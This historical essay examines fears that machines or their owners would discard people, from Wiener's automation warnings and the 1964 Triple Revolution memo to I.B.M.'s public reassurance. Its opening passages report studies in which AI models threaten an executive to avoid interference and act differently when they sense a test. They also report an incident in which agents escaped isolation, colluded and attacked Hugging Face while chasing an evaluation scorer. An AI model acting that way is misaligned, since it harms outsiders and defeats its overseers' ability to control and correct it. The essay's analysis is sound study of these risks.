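Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested the complaint about narrow options directly by running the same scenario on ten models and averaging the results over many conditions. Without any safeguard, the models made the threat in 38.73 per cent of runs. When they could refer the matter to an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the figure fell to 1.21 per cent. The critics were therefore largely right that the forced choice produced the high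 rates. But this also means that the models' conduct depended on whether somebody had thought to provide another option, and Wiener's complaint was that people often don't think of such things.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the report it issued with that model, found that the newer model almost never misbehaved in scenarios of this kind but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, misconduct rose in some cases. Better training probably explains part of the improvement, but nobody can yet say how much of it would persist in a setting the model took to be real.

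### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in a case that occurred outside any simulation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the computer-security skills of a large group of these agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

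METR concluded that the agents seemed to care mainly about understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less about stealing the answers. It had access to the agents' messages and reasoning, which are better evidence than an outsider usually has of a person's motives, but its conclusion is still an inference from what they wrote.

Samuel's footnote about counting squares describes a small example of the same kind of gap. A system that learns from a score has, in effect, the score as its purpose, and its makers hope that raising the score will also mean doing the task. In the checkers program, a fixed rule ensured that it did. In July 2026 the agents focused on the scoring itself, and outsiders were harmed as a result. Samuel's claim that a machine's purposes come from its makers is still defensible, because OpenAI set up the evaluation and its scorer. The rest of his argument holds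 up poorly, since he meant it to reassure people who feared that machines would do things their makers never intended, as these agents did.

The timing also supports Wiener. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but for a week after the attack it did not know it had a reason to.

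### Did any of these machines judge people unnecessary?

Nothing in this evidence shows that the models treated people as expendable. In the simulated companies, they acted against one man because he was about to interfere with them. Threatening to expose someone is useful only if his decision matters, so a model that does this is treating the man as an obstacle with power over it, which is nearly the opposite of treating him as expendable.

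Anthropic's most extreme scenario comes closer to machines disposing of people. In a setup the researchers called extremely contrived, a majority of the models took an action that would have led to the executive's death, but they did so because of what he was about to do. The models did not propose getting rid of people who were no trouble to them, though the researchers did not test whether they would.

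The agents in the Hugging Face incident do not seem to have had any view of people. METR's account links their motive to a scoring system, and they attacked the company only because that was where they looked. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, its engineers were harmed by machines pursuing a goal, but unlike him they had not given the machines that goal.

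## Would machines discard people, or would their owners?

Norbert Wiener first feared that owners would use machines to replace people, and later that people would lose control of machines. By 1964, the fear of displacement had reached Congress and the White House.

### Not worth hiring at any price

Wiener drafted an essay on the machine age for The New York Times in 1949, but it never appeared. John Markoff, a reporter at the newspaper, later learned that the Sunday editor had asked for a second draft and then wanted to combine it with the first, which the paper had not kept. Wiener was travelling in Mexico by then, and he gave up. The scholar Anders Fernstedt found the second draft at M.I.T. in 2012.

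Wiener (1949) wrote in *The Machine Age* that power machines had replaced human energy, and that computing machines would replace human judgement at all but fairly high levels. Gauges and photoelectric cells would feed readings to a computer, which would turn shafts, heat boilers and let chemicals into tanks. He thought a machine could do roughly anything that people can do "in a clear and intelligible way". The ordinary factory worker would become "not worth hiring at any price". He expected an industrial revolution "of unmitigated cruelty" if factories kept valuing people as they did then.

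Wiener had an argument for the words "at any price". In the passage of *Cybernetics* that Radical Notes reprints, he pointed out that no wage a pick-and-shovel labourer can live on is low enough to compete with a steam shovel. If a machine costs *c* an hour and does the work of *k* labourers, an employer saves money by hiring labourers only if each accepts less than *c*/*k*. For example, with invented figures, if a shovel costs $10 an hour and replaces 50 men, the employer saves money only by paying each man less than 20 cents an hour. A man who needs a dollar an hour to live cannot accept that.

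Wiener expected computers to devalue the simpler work of the brain, as earlier machines had devalued manual labor. Some scientists and administrators would keep their value, as some skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but the average person would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

The steam shovel example is weak because it covers the wage for only one job. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a blog post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a borrowed example to show why this matters. If a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, then 30 units make ten hot dogs in buns. When automation cuts the labour in a hot dog to one unit, some workers move to making buns, and the same 30 units make fifteen of each. Nobody has to lose his job permanently, but only if people want more hot dogs and bun-making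 hasn't been automated too. Wiener doubted the second condition because he expected machines to take over every job that somebody could describe clearly.

He returned to the subject in a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, saying that a man could no longer generate enough physical energy to buy his own food. He was right by a wide margin, since a fit labourer puts out about 75 watts over an eight-hour day, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours, which an American household could then buy for less than two cents. Labourers still earned wages because they could also see what needed doing and follow instructions, abilities that the new machines threatened to replace.

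Wiener answered that "we can no longer value a man by the jobs he does", and that people had to value him as a man. He also said that automation no longer fit laissez-faire economics. Neither remark settles who would support a man who lost his job to a machine.

### The letter to Walter Reuther

In August 1949, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, that a leading corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control devices (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He could have recommended a small, cheap, fast computer with artificial sense organs, which would lead to the factory without employees, but he had refused to help because he did not want to be responsible for the unemployment. He guessed that the situation would become critical in ten to twenty years, or within two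 if a war made it urgent to replace workers who had joined the armed forces.

Norbert Wiener wrote to the union leader Walter Reuther that refusing to advise industrialists was not enough, since somebody else would soon give them the same advice. He offered to support Reuther, without pay, in either of two policies. The union could help to produce the machines and put the profits into an organisation for the benefit of labour, or it could try to suppress the ideas behind the machines.

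In the steam-shovel calculation, the labourer loses his wage and the shovel's owner gains from the saving. If the labourer owned a share of the shovel, he would receive part of that gain. Ownership therefore affects the harm done by displacement, but not the harm done by a machine that nobody can stop in time.

Reuther and Wiener corresponded, and the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) contains copies of letters from 1949 to 1952, but the unions never adopted either plan. Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* describes a similar failure with a leader of the typographers' union, whom Wiener warned, correctly, that machines would take over the trade within a generation. Wiener blamed the fact that union officials came straight from the workbench and had to spend their time on disputes over pay and conditions. In 1955 Reuther's union won a more modest protection from Ford,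 payments to workers during layoffs.

Newspapers preferred the gloomier side of Wiener's message. The Brooklyn Daily Eagle told readers in August 1950, in a story reprinted by the blog Afflictor, that if Russia did not ruin them, robots would. It quoted Wiener's forecast of a "decade or more of ruin and despair". The Marxist writer Paul Mattick (1962) quotes Wiener's prediction that the slump of the 1930s would seem a pleasant joke compared with what was coming.

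Industrialists thought this was silly. Time's *Automation* covers a speech in which Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, pointed out that the number of American telephone operators rose by 159,000, or 79 per cent, between 1940 and 1950, even though telephone companies had brought in dial telephones. This is fair evidence that a machine which takes over part of a job can leave more people doing the rest, but weaker evidence about a machine that takes over the whole job. Later automatic exchanges eliminated most operators' jobs.

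### The Triple Revolution

On 22 March the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about upheavals in weapons, civil rights and production. It dealt mostly with production, and used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, *Scientific American* publisher Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald prepared the text.

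Twenty-six people signed the letter, and the printed pamphlet lists nine more. They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal (who noted that he did not entirely agree), Michael Harrington, who wrote about poverty in *The Other America*, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, two leaders of Students for a Democratic Society, a retired brigadier general and the Detroit car worker James Boggs. Only two of the 35, Alice Mary Hilton and Louis Fein, gave automation or computers as their field.

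The committee argued that an industrial economy shares out its goods through jobs, so that people without jobs cannot buy what the machines produce. Their lack of money puts other people out of work, and the country ends up with idle factories and poor people at the same time. The members offered these figures:

- Output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, and they expected it to rise faster still.
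- A durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced.
- Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent during the 1960s, and stood at about 30 per cent among Black teenagers.
- Some 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official number, because many had stopped looking.

They expected private industry to create few new jobs. They also repeated Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz's warning that the economy threatened to create a "human slag heap".

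"The Triple Revolution" (1964) mainly proposed giving every individual and family an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. For the transition, it proposed training 100,000 more teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, building up to a million low-cost homes a year, developing rapid transit, raising taxes on excess profits, and using government licensing to control how fast cybernation spread. It supported the planned expansion of cybernation as a way to free people from pointless toil.

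*Life* (1964) called the members "far-out thinkers". The White House sent them a polite reply, promising "thoughtful consideration" and noting that the President had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. A Senate subcommittee discussed such a commission at a hearing on 6 July, published in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted most of the members' analysis but held that capitalism could not cure the problem, because it needs people to earn wages so that they can buy its goods, yet it raises productivity by eliminating labour. In *Fortune*, Burck answered such fears by arguing that computers would sustain growth.

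### What happened to the jobs

Burck was right about the next five years. These are the annual averages of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, which count civilians only:

| Year | Unemployment | People in work |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 5.2% | 69.3 million |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 71.1 million |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 72.9 million |
| 1967 | 3.8% | 74.4 million |
| 1968 | 3.6% | 75.9 million |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 77.9 million |

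The share of adults working or looking for work also rose slightly, so people were not simply giving up the search, as the committee had suspected.

The committee's own arithmetic helps to show where it went wrong. The number of jobs equals output divided by output per worker, so for small changes

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in productivity

If productivity grows by 3.5 per cent a year and the labour force by about 1.5 per cent, output has to grow by 5 per cent a year just to keep unemployment steady. With national output of roughly $600 billion, that is $30 billion a year, the figure the committee gave. It thought that bringing unemployment down to an acceptable rate would take another $40 to $60 billion, and that demand could not grow that fast.

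Demand did grow that fast. By today's official figures, output rose by about $129 billion over 1965 and 1966, though higher prices account for part of this. Subtracting the $60 billion needed over two years just to keep unemployment from rising leaves $69 billion, a little more than the committee asked for, and unemployment fell below 4 per cent. So the committee was about right on the relation between output and jobs, but wrong to think that nobody could raise demand enough.

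Congress had cut taxes in 1964, and from 1965 the Vietnam War increased military spending, which the committee had already called a prop for the economy. The armed forces also grew by about 850,000 people between 1964 and 1968. If all of them had been looking for work instead, unemployment in 1968 would have been about 4.6 per cent. That is still well below 5.5 per cent, but the estimate leaves out the civilians whom arms factories hired.

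Other predictions also failed. Productivity growth slowed instead of speeding up, especially after 1973. Unemployment among Black Americans, which the committee did not expect to fall substantially, fell by about a third between 1964 and 1969, though it stayed at roughly twice the white rate. The commission Johnson wanted reported in 1966 that machines eliminate particular jobs but not work in general. Although it did not accept the committee's forecast, it recommended a similar remedy, a minimum income for families.

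Wiener's dates were also wrong. The ten to twenty years he gave Reuther ended in 1969, when unemployment was lower than when he wrote. The blog post about his forecast concludes that he was naive and had not absorbed ordinary economics. It does report that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to automation in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but American manufacturers as a whole kept adding jobs until 1979.

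Some readers defended Wiener in the comments. One cited the fall in the share of American men working or looking for work, from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to about 70 per cent some sixty years later. The decline is weak evidence by itself, because over the same period more young men stayed in education, men lived longer after retiring, and many more women earned wages. A better defence is that Wiener was predicting what would happen once machines could do routine mental work in general, and in 1969 they could do only a small part of it. On this reading, he was mainly wrong about how soon machines would be able to do the rest.

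In a footnote, two committee members, Theobald and Boggs, dissented from the public works and other transitional measures because they thought machines rather than people would fill any new openings. If that is true, raising demand puts more machines to work instead of helping the unemployed, and the calculation above no longer applies. It was false in the 1960s, when firms still had to hire to increase output. Whether it stays false depends on what machines can learn to do, which employment figures from the 1960s cannot show.

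### The Soviet quarrel over cybernetics

In the early 1950s Soviet writers blamed owners more harshly than the committee did, and they counted Wiener on the owners' side. Adamson quotes their charge that cybernetics was a "bourgeois perversion" meant "to transform workers into an extension of the machine". The 1954 edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, a standard Soviet reference book, called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience and said that imperialists dreamed of replacing the living worker, who fights for his interests, with a machine, in industry and in war.

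One complaint is that the capitalist keeps the worker but uses him as a machine part, and the other is that the capitalist gets rid of him. The steam-shovel calculation leaves out a motive for getting rid of him, which is that machines don't strike and mechanical soldiers don't mutiny. An owner might therefore prefer them even when they cost more than people.

Wiener had said much the same in *Cybernetics*, where he wrote that labour competing with mechanical slaves must accept the conditions of slavery, and that power always ends up with the most unscrupulous. The Soviet critics were accusing him of wanting what he had warned against. Slava Gerovitch's history of Soviet cybernetics, *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), attributes this to many of them repeating one another's articles without having read Wiener's book. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers were building their own computers, and Sergei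 Lebedev had one running in Kiev in 1951.

The attacks ended after Stalin's death. In 1955 the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the military engineer Anatoly Kitov defended cybernetics in the country's leading philosophy journal as a serious theory of information, computers and automatic control. By 1962, Adamson notes, Che Guevara was telling Cuban planners to use a science long considered reactionary. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that the Soviets had institutes working on automation in at least eight cities, from Leningrad to Novosibirsk, and that they were slightly behind America in hardware but ahead in theory.

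Once cybernetics was respectable, the argument moved on to whether machines could equal people. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov argued in his 1961 lecture "Automata and Life" that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would itself be a thinking being. He thought it senseless to fear such things and wanted people to take satisfaction in being able to make them. Sobolev agreed, and when the literary critic Boris Byalik asked in print whether the scientists were serious, Sobolev answered that they were entirely serious.

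The charge that owners would discard people was no longer much use in a country where the state owned the factories, because it raised the awkward question of what a socialist state would do with people it did not need. State ownership does not settle that question. Any government that gets its goods, taxes and soldiers from machines, socialist or not, has less reason to keep its citizens content.

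### A rival fear or a first step?

In the early 1950s, Wiener thought the danger came from people, and his view makes the fear of displacement a rival to the fear of a takeover by machines. *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Hill, 2015) quotes his remark that people with a power complex find "the mechanization of man a simple way to realize their ambitions". On this view, talk of rebellious machines distracts from their owners.

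The remedies for the two fears conflict. A guaranteed income would protect a dismissed worker from an indifferent employer, but not from a machine that had a reason to get rid of him. The Triple Revolution committee also wanted the government to encourage cybernation, and anyone who feared that machines would one day do without people would see that as speeding up the danger. But slowing cybernation would have kept many people in the drudgery that the committee hoped to end.

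But the claims are compatible, and the economic one could help bring about the other. Machines would have to match people's abilities and keep themselves going before they could deliberately dispose of people, and employers have an ordinary commercial reason to pay for both. Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, wrote that the latest machines could practically repair themselves, and saw a growing potential to "organize human beings out of work" for the sake of efficiency. He exaggerated what the machines of 1964 could do, but he was right about the incentive. Machines could become independent of people without anyone wanting it, just as people in Butler's *Erewhon* become dependent on machines without anyone intending it.

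Displacement also weakens people's power to object. The critic Lewis Mumford, whom Hong quotes, argued in 1964 that large technical systems had finally overcome their greatest weakness, their dependence on people who might disobey. Workers can stop a factory by staying at home, but they lose that power when the factory no longer needs them. Some current writers on AI make this loss of bargaining power central to their case.

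Replacing factory workers with machines would not necessarily lead to a world without people, for two reasons. First, displacement does not show that machines would have purposes that people obstruct or do not serve, which is the third step of deliberate disposal. Second, firms can dismiss nearly everyone while still relying on a few people they cannot replace. Wiener thought that even the automatic factory would need scientists, engineers and a small group of highly skilled maintenance workers. A country could have mass unemployment and still have machines that would fail within weeks if those few people stopped work.

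Employers also need customers. Wiener expected a depression to ruin many industries, possibly including those that had automated, because workers without wages cannot buy much. Employers as a group therefore have a strong reason to keep people employed, though each firm has only a weak one because it sells mostly to other firms' workers. A machine that looked after itself and had nothing to sell would not have that reason.

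## Why did researchers treat the fear as a matter of public attitude?

Many researchers needed money and goodwill, and they thought public hostility was depriving them of both. Paul Armer said so openly. He issued "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" at RAND on 30 September 1960, two weeks after *Science* printed Samuel's reply to Wiener, and Datamation, a trade magazine for computer people, ran it in March 1963, according to a bibliography that Ptak (2011) reproduces. Armer wrote that he wanted to improve the climate for research on machine intelligence. He asked doubters only to tolerate the people trying to find out whether machines could think, not to change their own minds about it.

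Some of those people worked at RAND. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, the Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theory Program, and RAND programmers wrote much of it on a computer the Air Force had also funded. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes J. C. Shaw, one of the program's three creators, as saying that he saw artificial intelligence "not as the threat continually written about in science fiction" but as a way to go beyond operations research, the mathematical study of running organisations efficiently.

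Armer was right that the work had very little money. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to give $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, although two of the foundation's officers had doubts. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy, who organised the workshop, recalls how he and Marvin Minsky later started a project at M.I.T. They met the head of a laboratory in a corridor and asked him for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch. The head added six graduate students in mathematics, whom he had promised to support but did not know what to do with.

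### What Armer blamed

Armer mainly blamed wounded pride. People like to think that reasoning sets them apart, so they resent a machine that seems to do it. Turing had said much the same of intellectuals in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Armer's explanation is probably true of some people, but someone who wants machines to be stupid out of pride may still be right that they are.

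He also quoted a letter whose writer proposed calling the programs "problem solvers" because that would give less offence than "thinking machines". This is a sensible way to end a quarrel over words, since two people who agree about everything the Logic Theory Program does can still argue over whether it thinks. But the new name doesn't address the worry about what a machine will do, as in Wiener's example of a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner.

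Armer also blamed computer manufacturers' publicity, which could hurt researchers in two ways. Talk of giant brains frightened people, and talk of harmless adding machines made anyone seeking money to build a thinking program sound like a crank.

Finally, he appealed to competition with the Soviet Union, which by 1960 had stopped denouncing cybernetics and begun to fund it. He argued that if Americans were too squeamish to do the research, the Russians would do it. This was a shrewd argument to make at an institute that depended on Air Force money. But it would not reassure anyone who thinks the machines themselves are dangerous, because it gives both countries a reason to hurry. In 1998 I. J. Good concluded that people could not prevent machines from taking over, and he gave international competition as the reason.

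Armer quotes Samuel Butler on machine takeover, but the arguments he answers are that machines cannot be intelligent. His success in answering them strengthens Butler's worry. The most popular reassurance of the time was that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, and Armer showed how little that rules out. A reader who accepted everything he wrote would have had one less reason to feel safe, as well as a reason to fund the research.

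Wiener also thought the public had the wrong attitude toward machines. In his 1960 *Science* article, he complained that people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they did not properly understand how the new machines worked. Four years later, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether the prospect of far more powerful machines should frighten people, and he said it should if people applied them without understanding. Armer and Wiener were thus trying to change the public's mind in the same year, Armer because he thought people were too hostile to machines and Wiener because he thought they were too relaxed about them.

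### The fast moron

The relaxed attitude went back to the late 1940s, when newspapers began to call computers giant brains and the people who built them rushed to say that the machines only did arithmetic. Douglas Hartree's 1946 letter to The Times, which provoked Turing, was an early example. Computer people also liked to call the machine a fast moron, because it could add at enormous speed but somebody had to spell out every step.

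That was a fair description of how customers used computers around 1950, but a poor one of what a computer is, because the same machine that compares a worker's hours with forty can compare two logical formulas. The Logic Theory Program was doing this by 1956, so the line about arithmetic was out of date. The part about speed should not have reassured anybody, because the owner in Wiener's example would lose less money if his machine were slow.

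Manufacturers had their own reasons for wanting the public calm. The historian Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, collects some of the headlines they faced. Time asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman, and a few years later Collier's asked, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" Fortune suggested that it probably could, at least in an office. Ensmenger's best example of I.B.M.'s efforts to reassure people is a romantic comedy, and he dates those efforts to the early 1950s.

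In *Desk Set* (1957), Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who brings a computer called EMERAC into the reference library of a broadcasting company. Katharine Hepburn and her fellow librarians wrongly suspect that he wants to put them out of work. I.B.M. paid for part of the film and supplied the equipment and operators. The film opens in an I.B.M. showroom, and its credits prominently acknowledge the company. Ensmenger calls the film an unalloyed triumph for I.B.M. and quotes a reviewer who decided that automation was "plainly no menace to Kate".

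EMERAC, the computer in the film *Desk Set*, is lovable, fast and stupid. When a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew", meaning Corfu, it goes haywire and has to be fixed with a hairpin. The joke is that the machine takes its instructions literally and cannot tell what the person meant, which is what worried Wiener about war games. It is funny in a library because the mistake is obvious at once and does no harm.

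Ensmenger also notes that nobody in the film asks what happened to the payroll clerks after the company installed a second EMERAC in their department. Few companies dismissed large numbers of workers when they bought computers in those years, however, and he finds that the resistance came mostly from managers, whose authority the new systems threatened. A manager who objected to a computer because it would weaken his position was expressing an attitude, but one based on a fairly good understanding of the machine's effects.

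The same argument also appeared outside the industry's own publicity. In February 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC at M.I.T., whether people should halt computer technology before it was too late. According to the National Research Council, Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on artificial intelligence. Fano compared the computer to a knife, put the blame on the irresponsible person holding it, and added that nobody would think of banning knives just because some people kill with them.

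But Fano had just compared the technology to a river, which does not fit the comparison to a knife. He said people could control the flow with dams and waterworks but would be swamped if they tried to keep the river from reaching the sea. Unlike a knife, a river can do harm without anybody using it irresponsibly, and a dam has to be finished before the flood. The river is the better comparison, and it leads to Wiener's question of whether the controls will be ready in time. Fano seems to have offered it only as a reason not to attempt a ban.

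### Did I.B.M. drop the research to calm its customers?

Histories of computing often say that I.B.M. researchers did some of the first work on artificial intelligence, but that the company dropped it around 1960 because thinking machines frightened customers and shareholders complained about paying for the research. In this account, the company also sent out its salesmen to explain that a computer does only what people program it to do. If this is right, the most influential computer company in the world gave up a line of research to manage public feeling. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others.

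The credits of *Desk Set* alone are good evidence that I.B.M. tried to soothe the public. Its campaign began before the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so researchers' boasts about artificial intelligence cannot have started it.

The company probably also lost enthusiasm for the research. The National Research Council's history reports that its interest "cooled", and that an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for artificial intelligence. This is the most careful account of the matter, but it is indirect. It cites no document for the internal report, gives no motive and, by its own description, relies mainly on published accounts and interviews, with few original records.

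The claim about customers has a weaker basis. A typical version appears in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O* (Rozek, 2014), a column for users of I.B.M. machines. Rozek writes that the workshop's announcements scared customers so badly that orders for the I.B.M. 701 dried up, and that the company then suspended its research and issued the reassuring message. He gives no source, and he attributes to the workshop a prediction that Herbert Simon made in 1965, that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. If orders for the 701 did fall, another explanation is that I.B.M. was already supplying its successor, the 704. McCarthy recalled that he first met Nathaniel Rochester, the I.B.M. engineer who joined him in proposing the workshop, when the company was arranging to place a 704 at M.I.T.

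Neither Rozek nor the National Research Council mentions shareholders. The only evidence about the share price points the other way. According to a timeline published by the software company Stottler Henke, I.B.M.'s stock rose 15 points overnight after Arthur Samuel's checkers program appeared. The timeline gives no source either, and a rise in the early 1950s would not show what shareholders thought in 1960. The shareholder story may be true, but it sounds like something a disappointed researcher heard from his manager.

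People who were there recalled that I.B.M. took up the work, at least at first. McCarthy said that Minsky had suggested how a program might prove theorems in geometry, by trying to prove only what looked true in a diagram. Rochester decided that I.B.M. should pursue the idea, hired a new Ph.D., Herbert Gelernter, to work on it, and brought in McCarthy as a consultant. McCarthy thought at the time that the company was "a good bet" for the field. In June 1959 I.B.M. also issued Good's lecture as a research report, which included the remark that thinking machines might end in the extermination of the human race. A company terrified of alarming its customers would hardly have issued it, though few customers can have read it.

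Any firm might have cut back on this research even without nervous customers. It was expensive and had produced a program that played checkers, and its chief sponsor, Rochester, was away at M.I.T. for 1958 and 1959. Fear also did no visible damage to sales. Ensmenger puts the number of computers installed in the United States at about 5,400 at the start of the 1960s and more than 74,000 by 1970, growth of about 30 per cent a year.

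Samuel worked for I.B.M. when he told the readers of *Science* that machines have no will, a claim that would have suited the company's salesmen. It would be unfair to attribute the claim to his employer, though, because he was still making it in the 1980s, when he had no commercial reason to.

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, points out that insiders and developers wrote most histories of artificial intelligence. A story in which timid executives and a foolish public stopped promising research makes the researchers look good, as does Armer's theory of wounded pride. The story may still be true. Mirowski complains that Pamela McCorduck, whose interviews with the founders are the source of many such stories, had a particular tale in mind, and that Shaw, for one, rejected it.

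McCorduck's memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), has a better attested example of I.B.M.'s influence. She describes visiting Japanese companies in 1982, when their government was pushing them into a large project on artificial intelligence. People at Hitachi told her party that they were "followers of IBM" and would take up the subject willingly only when I.B.M. thought it worth doing. Meanwhile, I.B.M. researchers had used statistics to make large contributions to speech recognition. This was part of the old problem under a name that alarmed nobody, much as Armer's correspondent had recommended.

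### Life meets Shakey

The climate that Armer wanted to improve did improve, but because of military funding, which had little to do with attitudes. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, opened an office for computing, and its head, J. C. R. Licklider, considered artificial intelligence a key to better military command systems. ARPA gave money on a new scale to M.I.T., Carnegie Tech and Stanford, and some to the Stanford Research Institute, where a group under Charles Rosen built a robot called Shakey.

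Shakey was a box on wheels with a television camera. It planned its actions before moving around a few specially prepared rooms and pushing large blocks. In November 1970, Life magazine introduced it as "the first electronic person". The reporter, Brad Darrach, wrote as though the robot had a mind, and he asked Minsky at M.I.T. what would come next. According to Darrach, Minsky said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years and would then educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach also reported him as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back. He quoted Minsky as adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

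Minsky denied making the three-to-eight-year forecast. Other researchers complained that Darrach had made Shakey sound far more capable than it was. They were plainly right, and anyone who had watched the robot pause for minutes before pushing a block could tell that it was not a person.

Still, the complaints were about predicted dates and machines' abilities. Minsky's remark about pets would need an answer just as much if he had said that machines might take control in two hundred years. It is bleaker than Butler's comparison with horses and dogs, because Butler's people were still useful to the machines, while pets do no work and their position depends entirely on their owners continuing to like them.

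Researchers shared the blame with journalists for the exaggeration. According to the National Research Council, they "projected bold visions", which grew into excessive claims as they reached the public. Simon's 1965 prediction was exaggerated without any reporter's help. Inflated expectations hurt the researchers more than fear did. When the agency that funded Shakey began to want practical results, the Stanford group faced heavy criticism, even though its work on planning and machine vision has lasted.

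### A disagreement about machines

John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of M.I.T. disagreed about how sophisticated computers could become. In 1962 they took the rare step of publishing a joint paper about their disagreement, which they treated as a technical one. Both men knew how computers worked, and neither needed to attribute the other's view to vanity or fear. Selfridge also cared about the consequences. In a short piece on automation in the book that Good edited that year, he argues that being unemployed is a harder job than most and ought to be paid accordingly.

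Good's chapter in that book gives an example of this kind of technical disagreement. In a note, he passes on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with small artificial nerve networks could be very misleading, because a large network might behave differently, just as a full-sized bridge does not behave like a model of one. Good also expected that people could program a computer in ordinary typed language if, and only if, machines could translate almost perfectly. He agreed with Margaret Masterman, who worked on machine translation, that this would require a deep analysis of meaning.

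Experiments can settle these claims, and have since settled some of them. Networks with billions of connections do things that no small network ever did, so Fairthorne's warning was a good one. People now instruct computers in plain English, and the same systems translate very well, as Good predicted, though nobody first gave them the deep analysis of meaning that he and Masterman thought necessary. Research on public attitudes in 1962 could not have answered either question.

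An appeal to attitudes is fair when there is no argument to answer. Some people simply disliked the idea, and Armer could reasonably ask them to put up with research that harmed nobody. It is also fair when the dispute is over a word, or when the question is about feelings, such as whether office workers will use a machine they are afraid of.

Treating the fear as an attitude becomes an evasion when the people who hold it have given reasons. Even if Wiener had been vain, frightened and bad-tempered, his point that a machine can finish its work before anybody understands what it is doing would be just as strong, and a critic would still have to show that people can notice and intervene in time.

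McCorduck's memoir contains a clear case from 1983. Joseph Weizenbaum of M.I.T. had become the best-known opponent of artificial intelligence. Unlike most critics, he thought it could succeed, but he argued that people should not pursue it. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory there, told McCorduck over lunch that Weizenbaum "used to believe about ten percent" of what he said and had since convinced himself of the rest. McCorduck adds that the people who welcomed Weizenbaum's book were already uneasy about computers. She was on the other side, and he had attacked her work, so her portrait is not neutral. Even if it is accurate, it explains how Weizenbaum came to hold his views without addressing whether they were right.

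Motive matters most when people have to take somebody's word for something. A bit of arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that a person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new machine is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. The maker then announces that it is dangerous. If makers give such warnings 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real, and 60 per cent of the time when it is not, because warnings bring publicity, the odds should rise by

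0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

to 1.5 to 4, a chance of about 27 per cent. Had the warning come from someone with nothing to sell, who would give a false one only 30 per cent of the time, the odds would rise threefold to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. The figures are invented. They show that a selfish motive makes a warning weaker evidence, though it would be a mistake to count the warning as evidence of safety. The same goes for reassurance. I.B.M. would have wanted the public calm whether or not computers were harmless, so *Desk Set* should have moved nobody much.

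### When the companies gave the warning

In the 1950s manufacturers had reassured a nervous public, but by 2023 the leading AI companies were warning of the danger themselves. In May of that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the statement. Sceptics suspected the companies of using such warnings to promote their products.

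Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep learning group, told the Australian Financial Review that October that some large companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open-source systems. He said frightened governments would write rules that only big firms could afford to follow. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for such rules. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was giving its models away and strict rules would have hurt it.

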